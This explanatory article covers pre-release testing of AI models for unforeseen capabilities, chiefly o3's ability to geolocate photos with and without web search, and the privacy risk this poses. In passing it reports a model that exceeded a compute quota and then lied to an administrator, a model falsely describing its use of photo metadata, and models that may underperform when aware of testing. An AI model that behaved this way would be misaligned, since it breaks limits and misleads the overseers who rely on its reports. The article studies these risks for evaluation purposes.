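# Testing language models before release for unexpected capabilities that come from tools and web browsing

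## What is an unanticipated capability, and what do tools add to a model?

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text, and usually images, to continue whatever input it receives. Products such as ChatGPT add software that lets the model call other programs, such as a search engine, a Python interpreter or an image editor. Before a company releases such a system, it runs tests, partly to find out what the system would let a malicious person do. Those tests start from a list of capabilities to check for, but general-purpose systems often turn out to have capabilities that nobody listed. The best documented example is geolocation, which here means working out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, without location data stored in the file. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 model found that it could often do this.

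In an ordinary request, a user uploads a holiday photo of a steep street with a tram line, a café awning and hills behind, and types "where is this?"

A model with no tools has to answer from the picture, the question and whatever training left in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the tiles and overhead wires resemble those in many captioned pictures of Lisbon, the model will probably answer "Lisbon", and it may well be right. But if the café's name is on the awning in letters too small to read, the model cannot enlarge them. Even if the name is legible, the model cannot look up a café that never appeared in its training data. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate text (its "chain of thought") before it answers, can consider the clues for longer, but it still has only the clues it started with.

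### The tool-calling loop

A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, breaks the process into five steps:

1. The application, which is the program that sits between the user and the model, sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, what it does and what arguments it takes.
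2. The model replies with a tool call. This is a piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments, for example a weather function with "Paris" as the location.
3. The application runs the function.
4. The application sends the model the whole history again, now with the call and its output added.
5. The model writes a final answer, or it writes another tool call and the cycle repeats.

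The model itself never runs anything. It produces text, and the application acts on that text. The result reaches the model only by being added to its context, the text and images it is working from at that moment. By default, the model's output determines whether it uses a tool and how many times, but the programmer can force it to use a particular tool, allow only some tools, or forbid them all. A tester can therefore run the same model on the same questions with and without a given tool. A developer can also add a tool to a model it tested months earlier without changing the model.

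Browsing, the tool that matters most for what follows, means searching the web and opening and reading pages while working on a request. OpenAI's *Web search*, another guide for programmers, lists three actions for reasoning models: run a search, open a page, and find text within a page. The model can refine its searches as it reads the results. Programmers can limit the search to chosen sites, block others, or switch off live access so the tool returns only cached or indexed material.

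With these tools, the model might work out where the holiday photo was taken. It calls an image tool to crop the awning, and the enlarged crop enters its context, where the name is readable. A search for the name returns cafés in three cities. Only one of those cities has trams, so the model opens that café's page and finds a street address. It then searches for pictures of the street and compares the hills with those in the photo. No single step is remarkable, and a patient person with a search engine could do them all. The gain comes from chaining the steps, because each result narrows the next query and helps turn a vague first guess into something the model can check.

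OpenAI published real runs of this kind when it launched o3. In an example from *Thinking with images* (2025), a user uploads a photo of a notebook and asks what is written on it. The model loads the image, finds the text upside down, rotates it and crops the lower part, though the user asked for none of those steps. Cropping and zooming help even without the web. OpenAI reports that its visual reasoning approach reached 95.7% accuracy on V*, a benchmark of visual search within images, without relying on browsing. OpenAI also reports that models make redundant tool calls and misread images even when the tool steps were sensible. Models may also take different routes on different attempts at the same problem, some of which end in wrong answers, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a problem.

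The same tool can also add different amounts to different models. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge on which browsing raised o3's score by 7% but did not improve the smaller o4-mini's. Testers call the difference between the scores with and without browsing the browsing uplift. A high score with browsing can also mean that the model found the answers online. This is a form of contamination, which covers any score that is too high because the model saw or looked up the answers. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini, AI models that think with images*, company executives presented the two as complete AI systems that chain tools together, not just as improved models. If that description is right, testers need to specify the tools before they can say definitively what o3 can do.

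### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

A capability is something a system can do when someone makes a competent attempt to get it to, whether or not it normally would. People who call a capability unanticipated may mean that the developer did not target it in training or did not test for it before release, or that nobody foresaw it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Developers don't specifically train a general-purpose model for most of what it does. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, its 2023 model with image input, to predict the next word and then to produce outputs that human trainers preferred. Neither objective is specific to reading menus or naming mushrooms. OpenAI did train o3 to use tools in general. ETCentric's *OpenAI Introduces New Models That Can Reason with Images* quotes the company's announcement that the models "are trained to reason about when and how to use tools". Geolocation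 was probably a by-product of that training and of general skill with images. OpenAI's launch examples included an economics problem set and a screenshot of a software error. Only OpenAI knows for certain, though, and an outsider can rarely prove that a company did not train for something.

It is easier to check whether a developer tested for a capability, at least as far as its published reports show. OpenAI's report on o3 gives no result for geolocation. This omission doesn't show whether the capability was surprising. A developer may leave out a test because it considers the matter minor, because an earlier model did poorly, or because nobody thought of it, and the report would look the same in all three cases.

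The strongest claim is that nobody foresaw a capability, and for geolocation it is false. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the company had measured geolocation and identified the privacy risk. o3's skill at geolocating photographs was therefore foreseen, although it was probably untargeted and, as far as the public record shows, untested.

People can also foresee a capability only in part. In the same 2023 document, OpenAI wrote that combining text and vision would bring new capabilities from the intersection of the two. Someone can expect new capabilities of that general kind without predicting any particular one. A forecast can also be right about the kind of capability but wrong about the amount. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. It had projected that length from past trends, and OpenAI reports that o3 exceeded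 the projections.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer that knew of a capability but skipped the test can add that test next time, but a capability nobody has thought of must first be found by someone searching without knowing what to look for.

### Tests of capability, willingness and safeguards

For any capability, testers can ask whether the system has it, whether the system tends to use it, and whether anything stops the system from using it when a user wants it to. For the holiday photo, a capability test would measure how close the system gets to the true location when testers do all they can to get its best performance. A willingness test would check how the system responds when a user casually asks where a stranger's selfie was taken. If the system has a rule against answering, a safeguard test would check whether rewording the question gets around it.

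Capability tests depend on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. For some tests, OpenAI trains a "helpful-only" version of a model, which responds even to unsafe requests, because refusals can hide what a model knows. On long questions about creating biological threats, for example, the helpful-only o3 scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates refused every step of operational planning.

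Models can also do more when testers give them more help. OpenAI built a simulated network belonging to a small online shop and asked its models to break in and reach sensitive data. Neither o3 nor o4-mini succeeded alone or with a rough plan as a hint, but both succeeded fairly reliably when given part of the solution code. Nobody can be sure that real attackers will stay at the level of help the testers chose. A failed test shows only that this amount of effort was not enough, so OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what the models can do. It says that longer runs, further training and "novel interactions", among other things, could reveal more.

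Willingness tests, also called "propensity" tests, measure what a model does when nobody is forcing the behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave a model a quota of 100 units of computing credit, too few for its task, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator asked about the usage, it falsely reported that it had kept to the limit. In a separate test, Apollo instructed o3 to sabotage another model. OpenAI says the sabotage test measured capability, because the instruction had supplied the goal.

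Willingness tests are limited because a model may behave differently in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and suspects that this made the newer model underperform on biology tests. If he's right, test awareness could affect capability tests too. His evidence is indirect. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology while one outside evaluator found large improvements, but the results could also differ because the two sets of tests measured different things.

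A safeguard is anything that stops people from using a capability harmfully, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, blocklists of websites, or monitoring of accounts. Testers attack safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, o3 avoided unsafe output on 97% of prompts from StrongReject, an academic collection of common jailbreaks. That score covers only known attacks, and new ones may succeed more often. It also doesn't measure capabilities that have no safeguard because nobody thought they needed one. Safeguards can also block too much. When o3 called the image generator, the system passed only 55% of the checks for needless refusal, compared with 86% when the older GPT-4o called it.

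### Where the tests sit before a release

OpenAI's account of o3 says the company ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate versions of the model, which is fairly typical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that also repeats its evaluations as a model nears or completes training, and that equips the tested version with the tools a particular attacker might use.

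Red teaming means having people or models try to make a system behave badly, so that its developer finds the faults before others do. OpenAI then gave outside red teamers near-final versions of o3 and o4-mini alongside two older models, with the names hidden, and asked them to produce conversations with images in which at least one model gave an unsafe answer. Such an exercise compares how safe the answers look, so it could easily miss a new ability whose results look helpful.

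Specialist organisations also tested early versions, often in a hurry. METR's work on the two models spanned 15 days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that short deadlines, limited access to the model and limited information about it can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

Some developers also give a limited group of users early access. Over a thousand people tried GPT-4V for three months before its general release, and OpenAI found that a fifth of the prompts it sampled were requests for general descriptions of an image, including plain "where" questions. Early access shows a developer what people ask for, which it can only guess when writing internal tests.

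The last round tests the launch candidates, the versions the developer may ship. For o3, these tests were automated. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then compared the results with the thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks. At the time, the framework tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not the ability to work out where a photo was taken. The group judged that o3 fell short of the "High" level in all three tracked categories.

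A model can cross a threshold and still be released. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the even higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it in November 2026 with stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not release its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found that model lacking at "staying within scope and authorization", which concerns what a model is willing to do rather than what it is able to do.

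Developers release a model with a system card, a document that reports their tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes itself as a report of the work to understand and mitigate the model's safety risks before deployment. Recent cards are long, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in separate parts. The card is usually outsiders' main evidence of what a developer tested, but the developer decides how complete it is.

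## How does a model work out where a photo was taken, and how much does web search help?

Simon Willison's blog post *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (April 2025) describes how o3 tried to locate one of his own photos. He took it from an outdoor bar near his home in El Granada, a small town on the California coast. It shows a bit of road, a house with a white picket fence, two parked vehicles and some hills under a grey sky, with no obvious landmark. He typed "Guess where this photo was taken", and o3 worked for 6 minutes and 48 seconds.

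At the start of the run, o3 wrote that it could not see the image. It then listed what was in the picture: small houses, a picket fence, a fire pit that suggested a café, olive trees and California poppies. From these clues it named the towns of Cambria and Morro Bay as its first candidates, before zooming in on anything. Those candidates came from the whole picture and from associations the model had learned in training.

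Next, o3 tried to confirm the state. A number plate was too small to read, so the model wrote Python code to crop and enlarge the area around it, and judged that the plate followed the standard California design. It kept cropping and comparing for six more minutes, making 25 crops in all. It based its final answer on the plate, the coastal plants and cloud, the low pastel cottages, and the green hills with no high peaks behind them. o3 chose Cambria, which is about 200 miles from the bar, and gave "Half Moon Bay–El Granada" as its second guess, which was correct.

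Willison mentions no web search in this run. If the bar's name had been in the frame, o3 could have looked it up, as in the earlier café awning example, but a picket fence and some poppies gave it very little to search for.

### Clues from outside the photo

Willison had to switch off ChatGPT's memory to test o3 fairly, because with memory on, o3 used his earlier conversations to help it guess. Google's Gemini had a similar problem, answering that its "current location context" was El Granada. When Willison sent the photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's API instead, the model confidently but wrongly named a restaurant in Cayucos.

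Willison later found that o3 also had his rough location, Half Moon Bay, presumably as part of its search feature. This weakens the session as evidence, because o3's second guess, the correct one, was that town. But a model relying on the hint would probably not have made a town 200 miles away its first guess. Willison then tried photos from rural Madagascar and urban Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from where he was, and found the answers convincing. He had uploaded screenshots, which don't carry the location data (EXIF tags) that a phone stores in the original file. He also passed on one user's report of a run in which o3 read those tags and then gave a false account of it.

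To measure geolocation, a tester has to withhold the conversation history, the account's location and the file's metadata from the model. Otherwise a good score may only show that the model was given the answer.

### Strong clues and weak ones

Willison's photo had mostly weak clues. Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how much different kinds of clue help. They gave several models Google Street View panoramas from large cities around the world, then had another model label the clues in the reasoning of the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini mentioned building style in 97% of cases. Its errors were smallest when it mentioned transit nodes, such as stations and bus stops, followed by written text. Its errors were large when it mentioned vehicles, probably in part because Street View blurs number plates.

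Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of the 300 panoramas within 1 km and about 82% within 25 km. For every model, the average error was far larger than the median because a minority of very bad guesses pulled the average up. Zhang and Cheng explain that a model either finds a clue that almost identifies the place or relies on general impressions. An impression such as "Spanish colonial architecture" suggests Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, and choosing the wrong one produces an error of thousands of kilometres.

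o3's accuracy also varies widely in casual tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* quotes a reader who tested it on five photos. o3 located one exactly, placed another in the right country, put two in the wrong part of the Mediterranean, and put the last on the wrong continent even after a hint.

Zhang and Cheng describe three stages of reasoning: the model perceives the image, analyses it against what it knows, then verifies its answer by calling Google Maps and Street View to compare views. But they mention only a prompt and an image in their set-up, so the model may have written that it was consulting a map without having access to one. A chain of thought isn't always an accurate record of how the model got its answer.

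Removing a clue and seeing what changes gives better evidence. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed o3 a photo with a distinctive stainless-steel cross, and the model correctly identified a church in the Chinese city of Suzhou. When they covered the cross, o3 still identified the city from the skyline and the broad stretch of water, but not the church. In other photos with several good clues, covering one sometimes made little difference.

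### How much information a location takes

Finding the city and finding the building are separate problems, and information theory gives a way to compare them. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts the possibilities in half. Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Suppose that a photo could come from anywhere on it with equal probability, and that a guess is right to within a distance r. The guess has then narrowed the possibilities to a circle of area πr², and the information gained is

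bits = log₂(149,000,000 / πr²), with r in kilometres.

A guess within 25 km narrows the location to a circle of about 1,960 square kilometres, which is one part in 76,000 of Earth's land, or about 16 bits of information. A guess within 564 metres narrows it to almost exactly one square kilometre, which is one part in 149 million, or about 27 bits. Someone who already knows the location to within 25 km therefore needs about 11 more bits to choose among roughly 2,000 neighbourhoods of one square kilometre each.

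People take far more photos in Paris than in the Sahara, so the assumption that every square kilometre is equally likely is wrong, and a sensible guesser has some of those bits before seeing the photo. The figures are still useful for comparing clues. California has about 400,000 square kilometres of land, so a California number plate gives about 8.5 bits. Clues also overlap. Once the plate has established the state, the poppies add little, because they mostly rule out places that the plate has already ruled out. The hint that Willison was near Half Moon Bay gave about 16 bits by itself, nearly twice as much as the plate.

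Plants, climate, road markings and building styles vary over large regions, so they can supply many of the first 16 bits but rarely the last 11. Those have to come from local detail, such as a street sign, a shop name or an unusual building. The model can match that detail to a point on the map from memory if the place appeared often enough in its training data. Otherwise it needs to look the place up. On this reasoning, web search should help a good deal with finding the right street but only a little with finding the right region.

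### What models manage without tools

Luo and colleagues built a test, DoxBench, that uses the 564-metre distance as one of its measures. This equals 1,850 feet, the radius within which California's privacy law treats a person's location as "precise geolocation". The researchers took the test's 500 photos themselves with iPhones in six parts of California, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. They staged more than 100 scenes to imitate the selfies and snapshots that people post online. Many earlier tests used landmarks, tourist spots and street scenes, often at low resolution. The main classes of photo in DoxBench are a person in a public place, a home with nobody in view, and a person at a home. A small additional class shows the surroundings mainly as reflections, for example in car bodies or glass.

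The researchers asked 13 models "Where is it?" and required an address in a fixed format, once with one guess and once with three. For comparison, they recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They wanted non-experts, defined as ordinary users who can search the internet but have less than six months' experience of geolocation. The table gives the share of photos that the people and some of the models placed within 564 metres of the correct location.

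| | One guess | Three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-experts | 6.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| o3 | 14.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% | 22.0% |

Luo and colleagues ran the o3 in this table through OpenAI's programming interface, without tools such as search or zooming, and it still found the neighbourhood more than twice as often as people did. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, came within a percentage point of o3. This is probably the best evidence that models can geolocate photos without browsing or even a long chain of thought.

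Reasoning about visual clues helps somewhat. When the researchers told four models without built-in reasoning to analyse the clues before answering, the models' accuracy within 564 metres rose by an average of about 5 percentage points on photos they had already given a location for.

In the same results, after the researchers removed outliers, 99% of o3's answers were in the right metropolitan area. But it found the right census tract, roughly a neighbourhood, for only 71 photos, and the right block for 34. The 99% somewhat overstates o3's ability, since all the photos came from a few big urban areas in one state, and a model that recognises California and guesses a large city will often be right. Even so, o3 without tools had most of the first 16 bits and usually lacked the last 11.

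Luo and colleagues also combine accuracy with willingness to answer in a single score, GLARE. It uses the same arithmetic as above, but replaces r² with the median error times the average error, so that neither typical misses nor large ones dominate. It then multiplies the resulting bits by the share of photos for which the model gave a usable answer, and adds at most one bit for what answering or refusing might itself reveal.

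With one guess, o3 had a median error of 5.46 km and an average error of 13.56 km, which together give an area of about 233 square kilometres and a score of 19.3 bits. o3 gave a usable answer for 81% of photos, which lowers the score to 15.6, and the extra term raises it to 16.3. The published score is 1,628.50 because the researchers multiply every score by 100 to make comparison easier. They still label the column "bits", which will badly mislead readers who take it literally, since 27 bits are enough to find a photo's neighbourhood.

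The human score, converted in the same way, is 13.1 bits. o3's advantage of 3.2 bits means its answers left an area about nine times smaller to search. This comparison is rough, because removing outliers excludes the worst misses and a model can lose points by declining to answer even if it knows the place.

Newer models do well without the web too. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in an offline copy of Street View, where they could turn, zoom and walk between panoramas but not look anything up. The game GeoGuessr drops players somewhere in Street View and scores them on how close they guess. On 42 rounds from its world championship finals, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to missing by about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. But the players had one minute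 and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

The four best models at this task hardly moved, averaging at most about three steps between panoramas per location. They seem to have relied more on what they knew than on looking for extra evidence. Mao and colleagues found that the ability to identify a location was only weakly related to the ability to find objects that were out of view at the start. GPT-5.4 came third on one set of locations but tied for 18th at finding objects. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with good geographical knowledge will be good at finding missing clues, or the reverse.

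### What changes when the model gets tools

An appendix to DoxBench compares o3 with and without tools on a separate set of 50 Street View images from around the United States. o3 placed 16% of them within 564 metres without tools and 34% with tools, and its median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km. This fits the expectation that tools mostly help with the last few bits of information about a location. But the percentages represent only 8 and 17 photos, so chance could explain a fair part of the gap. Luo and colleagues describe the second version as o3 "with the internet search tool" in the text but "with tools" in the results, so the tools may also have included image cropping, which could explain some of the improvement.

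In another experiment, they reran a sample of photos that o3 had failed to locate without tools, either missing by more than 30 km or giving no usable answer. This time they used the ChatGPT website with tools on. With one guess per photo, the average error fell from 169 km to 43 km. The share of guesses in the right metropolitan area rose only from 56% to 61%, but the number in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine.

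The pattern is what one would expect if tools supply local detail, but the size of the gain is much harder to trust. Photos chosen because o3 failed on them will include some on which it was just unlucky, and its results on those would improve on a second attempt even without tools. The researchers also changed the interface along with the tools. Willison found that the ChatGPT website gave o3 the user's rough location, which would help any tester in California.

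Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, found that the effect of adding tools depends heavily on which tool a model gets. In their study, which came out before o3, they first tested models without tools on 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a median error of 183 km. They then tested models with tools on a subset of 319 images.

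One tool let the model request views in other directions from the camera's position and revise its guess up to four times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average error fell by 30.6% by its fifth guess, and GPT-4o's by 28.1%. The smaller GPT-4o mini improved by only 14.3%, nearly all of it on the second guess. These gains are little evidence of how much web search helps, because the tool supplied more pictures of the same spot, which someone with a single holiday photo wouldn't have.

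The other tool was Google Lens, a reverse image search that finds pictures on the web resembling a given one. GPT-4o made a guess, received the top ten results and guessed again. Its average error rose by 85%, from 793 km to 1,470 km, and its median error almost doubled. Jay and colleagues suspect that irrelevant results misled it. They also report that the share of guesses in the right country fell from 80% to under 4%, which is hard to believe when half the guesses were still within 368 km. Perhaps GPT-4o stopped filling in the country properly, or the scoring went wrong. Even without the country figures, the increase in distance errors shows that search results can make a model's guesses worse.

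### Why search sometimes makes guesses worse

The same problem has also appeared in systems built specifically for geolocation. *LocationAgent* (2026) describes a system that had to base every answer on evidence it had retrieved. With only text search, it found the right city less often than the underlying model did without search. It tended to send vague queries, such as "cities with supertall skyscrapers", and the results were too ambiguous to help. A model without search could still use what it had learned in training. Image search helped more than text search, probably because a written description loses much of what is in the picture.

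*REVERSE* (2026) addresses both weaknesses. Its model picks one region of the photo and searches for that crop instead of the whole scene. It must then mark which results it considers useful, and training rewards it for choosing well. In Jay and colleagues' test, by contrast, GPT-4o received ten results for the whole picture and had no special training in which of them to trust.

Search doesn't stand out among the other tools either. When the system in *SpotAgent* (2026) had only one tool, it placed 12.6% of photos within 1 km with web search, 12.1% with geocoding (converting place names into coordinates), and 11.5% with zooming. It did best at every distance when it had all the tools. *SpotAgent* concludes that the benefit comes from combining tools, as the café example suggests. *Thinking with Map* (2026) uses more specialised tools, giving its model map and satellite views, and notes that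 some researchers see very little benefit in general web search for this task.

These systems use different models and training from o3, so their percentages don't apply to it, though the same basic difficulty probably does. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 leading models with web search available and found that search doesn't reliably improve results when the photo has few visual clues. A model can't search effectively for a place until it has noticed something specific about it.

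### Five rounds of GeoGuessr

Sam Patterson, a strong amateur GeoGuessr player, came closest to testing whether o3 itself depended on search when he played five rounds against it. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 identified all five countries correctly and twice landed within a few hundred metres. Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, adds that o3 made the better guess in only two rounds but won narrowly on total points. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the image files to test whether o3 was taking its answers from them. In one case the coordinates were for Bangkok, and o3 detected that they did not match the Andean scene.

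o3 searched the web in two of the rounds, in Austria and Ireland. In the Austrian round, the search looked decisive. A car's rear window showed the web address of a taxi company, and o3 looked up the town where the company was based. Patterson himself wrote at first that the search had probably mattered there, and had mattered less in Ireland. Readers objected that looking things up is against the rules of the game, so he ran both rounds again with search off. He reported that o3's guesses were nearly identical.

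So o3's visible reasoning made it look as if a search had produced the answer, when the search had apparently only confirmed it. Reading transcripts can give a wrong impression of a tool's effect, and the only way to measure that effect is to rerun the test without the tool. But only two rounds were rerun, and both guesses were good, so the reruns can't show how often search would correct a bad guess.

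### How much comes from the model, the image tools and search

The 50 American photos in DoxBench allow a rough estimate of how much tools help. o3 gave a usable answer for all of them both with and without tools, so refusals don't distort the comparison. Its GLARE score was 19.8 bits without tools and 23.8 with them. By this measure, about five-sixths of the information came from the model and the original picture, and about one-sixth from everything the tools added. The tools look more important when counting exact hits, since the share of answers within 564 metres roughly doubled. The four extra bits shrink the area left to search by a factor of 16, which matters little for identifying the country but would help a stalker a great deal in finding a house.

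It is harder to divide the tools' share between image handling and search. No test described here runs o3 on the same large set of photos with only cropping and then with only search. Willison suspects that cropping helps because the model first receives the picture at low resolution, but he doubts that one photo needed 25 crops. Patterson also thought much of the cropping was repetitive, and noticed that advertisements distracted o3. Cropping should help most when a photo contains small text, which also gives o3 something to search for, so the two contributions may not be separable even in principle.

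Browsing was therefore not the main cause of o3's ability to locate photos. If OpenAI had released o3 without web access, users would still have found that it could identify the region or city, and sometimes the neighbourhood, from ordinary snapshots. A developer that tests only without tools would see most of this capability but could seriously underestimate how often the model finds the exact street.

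## What had been tested before users found that o3 could locate photographs?

OpenAI had run a geolocation test without tools about a year and a half before it released o3. The GPT-4V system card, dated 25 September 2023, lists geolocation among OpenAI's privacy tests, next to tests of whether the model could and would name people in photos. The company used public datasets to measure "broad geolocation", such as naming the city in a picture. It noted that the skill could help someone find a place, but could also expose people who want to keep their location private.

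OpenAI was not very worried about the second use. GPT-4V usually identified nothing more precise than the city, which made it less likely that anyone would find a person's precise location "via the model alone". OpenAI reported no score with this finding, so outsiders can't tell how often the model was more precise.

### Why the 2023 result did not carry over to o3

The reassurance holds only if the model can't narrow a photograph's location beyond the city and the person using it has nothing else to work with, and neither was true of o3.

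Even without tools, o3 got past the city fairly often. In DoxBench, the test on California photos, it placed 14.7% of them within 564 metres with a single guess. That may sound low, but a stalker usually has more than one photo. If ten photos each had an independent 14.7% chance of a hit, the chance of at least one hit would be

1 − (1 − 0.147)¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

The 80% figure is only an illustration, because photos from one person's account aren't independent and the stalker would still have to work out which guess was right. Still, a model's performance "in most cases" seems a poor guide to privacy risk, because one exception may be enough for a stalker to find someone.

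Web search removes the other condition. In the café example, the hard part is recognising Lisbon and reading the awning. In 2023 a user could have taken the name and the city from GPT-4V's answer and typed them into a search engine, so the phrase "the model alone" described OpenAI's test better than it described what a determined user could do. With o3, the user no longer had to run that search.

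OpenAI's finding about GPT-4V may have been correct, but it covered one model without tools. It stopped being informative once the company offered a stronger model that could search the web.

### What OpenAI reported about o3 and images

OpenAI published the o3 system card on 16 April 2025, the day it released the model. The introduction describes models that crop and transform images and search the web while they reason. These are the tools that help most with identifying the street where a photo was taken.

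The card's privacy tests for images measured whether models refuse to identify a person from a picture. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to refuse, and it tested them with plain requests and with adversarial ones, which try to get around the refusal. o3, o4-mini and the older o1 all scored a perfect 1 on the plain requests. On the adversarial ones, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77.

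The company also tested for "ungrounded inferences", conclusions that the user's picture and text don't support, such as a guess at a woman's job from a photo of her. o3 scored 0.92 on the adversarial version and o1 scored 0.82. Both tests measure safeguards, so a model could do very well on them and still be excellent at finding addresses.

Neither test clearly covers the question "Where is this?" It doesn't ask who is in the photo, and a good answer isn't ungrounded, because it draws on the tram lines and hills visible in the picture. Taken literally, OpenAI's definition of an ungrounded answer might cover an address that the model found by searching, since the user never supplied it. But the company's examples, such as "who is more dangerous?", suggest that it meant judgements about people.

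OpenAI also reported how the models handled sexual and self-harm requests that came with images, and o3 scored 0.99 or better on all of them. The card includes a test of what the models could do with pictures, rather than what they would refuse, but it covers virology. Its 350 questions are about laboratory work that has gone wrong, and all the models scored above the human average of 40%.

The o3 system card reports no geolocation test in its 33 pages, and neither does the web version, to which OpenAI added material as late as April 2026. OpenAI may still have run a test without publishing the result. The 2023 card covered three image privacy tests: whether the model refused to name people, how accurately it named them, and geolocation. The 2025 card kept only the refusal test, just as the model gained tools that made geolocation testing more important.

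### The first days after release

At 4:45 pm New York time on 17 April, the day after o3's release, BGR (2025) reported that the trend of using it to locate photographs was already going viral. People were uploading images ranging from restaurant menus to selfies and telling o3 to imagine that it was playing GeoGuessr, according to TechSpot (2025). OpenAI's launch announcement had described how the new models examine parts of an image, but heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* notes that it never explicitly mentioned finding locations.

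In PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), staff gave ChatGPT eight of their own photos and counted five correct answers. They counted inconsistently. The five must include a photo from Athens that the model placed about a mile away, but they marked a photo from Prague wrong when the model placed it a 12-minute walk away. If the standard is the right town or better, the model got six. It also gave its wrong answers with near-certainty, for instance naming the wrong district of Istanbul when a reporter pressed it for detail.

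In TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT*, Lance Ulanoff tested o3 on two versions of the same selfie. In the first, his phone had blurred the background, and o3 could narrow the location only to Midtown Manhattan. He then uploaded the shot without the blur, and in 56 seconds o3 identified the address he was standing in front of, helped by a restaurant's name on a sign. This is one pair of photos, but it fits the earlier finding that the last few bits of information come from local detail. Ulanoff also found that his first success, with a beach in Cape Verde, meant little because the image's file name included part of the answer. o3 failed to identify a bookshop after several minutes of analysis and web searches, and it put his Antigua resort on the wrong side of the island.

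OpenAI's models could already locate photographs before o3. In a comparison by the news site TechCrunch, reported by TechSpot, the older GPT-4o gave the same answer as o3 more often than not, and did so faster, even though it can't crop or zoom as it reasons. o3 did clearly better on a picture of a purple rhino head mounted in a bar, correctly naming a speakeasy in Williamsburg, while GPT-4o guessed a British pub. Users could therefore have started the trend with the earlier model. Perhaps they didn't because GPT-4o only gave an answer, while o3 let them watch it zoom in on a number plate and reconsider its guesses. If so, what users discover depends partly on what the product shows them.

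Outsiders had also been studying the capability. Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public photos and records, tested Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard on geolocation shortly after Bard launched in the EU, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Jay and colleagues measured o1's accuracy before o3 was publicly released. KQED's *Stanford Students Develop AI That Can Pinpoint Your Photo Locations* reports that a group of graduate students built a specialised geolocation model and decided not to release the full version because of the privacy risk.

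### OpenAI's reply

When TechCrunch asked about the privacy concerns, OpenAI replied that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful in areas such as accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response". PetaPixel reprinted the reply on 18 April. Within two days of the release, OpenAI was presenting location-finding as a benefit of the model, although the model's system card reported no result for it.

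OpenAI said of the risks that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored accounts for abuse. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope for Vacation* (2025), which draws on an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, objects that these measures don't directly address the problem. The objection seems right for the safeguard on identity, because someone who stalks a former partner already knows who is in the photo and wants to know where she is.

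Training o3 to refuse requests for private information could help if the model treated the location of a selfie as private, but this training seems to have stopped few requests. o3 gave a usable location for 81% of the DoxBench photos, which included staged selfies, and it may have failed on some of the other 19% for reasons other than refusal. Outsiders cannot easily judge the effect of account monitoring, because only OpenAI sees who is caught.

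### Piper's beach and Alexander's photos

The most famous demonstration came later in April, when Piper gave o3 a photo of a plain stretch of sand with no landmark and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Scott Alexander describes the test in his Astral Codex Ten post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. In its explanation, o3 cited the colour of the sand, the style of a kite and the grey winter sky. Many readers didn't believe that these clues were enough, and suspected that o3 had read hidden metadata, remembered Piper's earlier conversations or traced her internet address.

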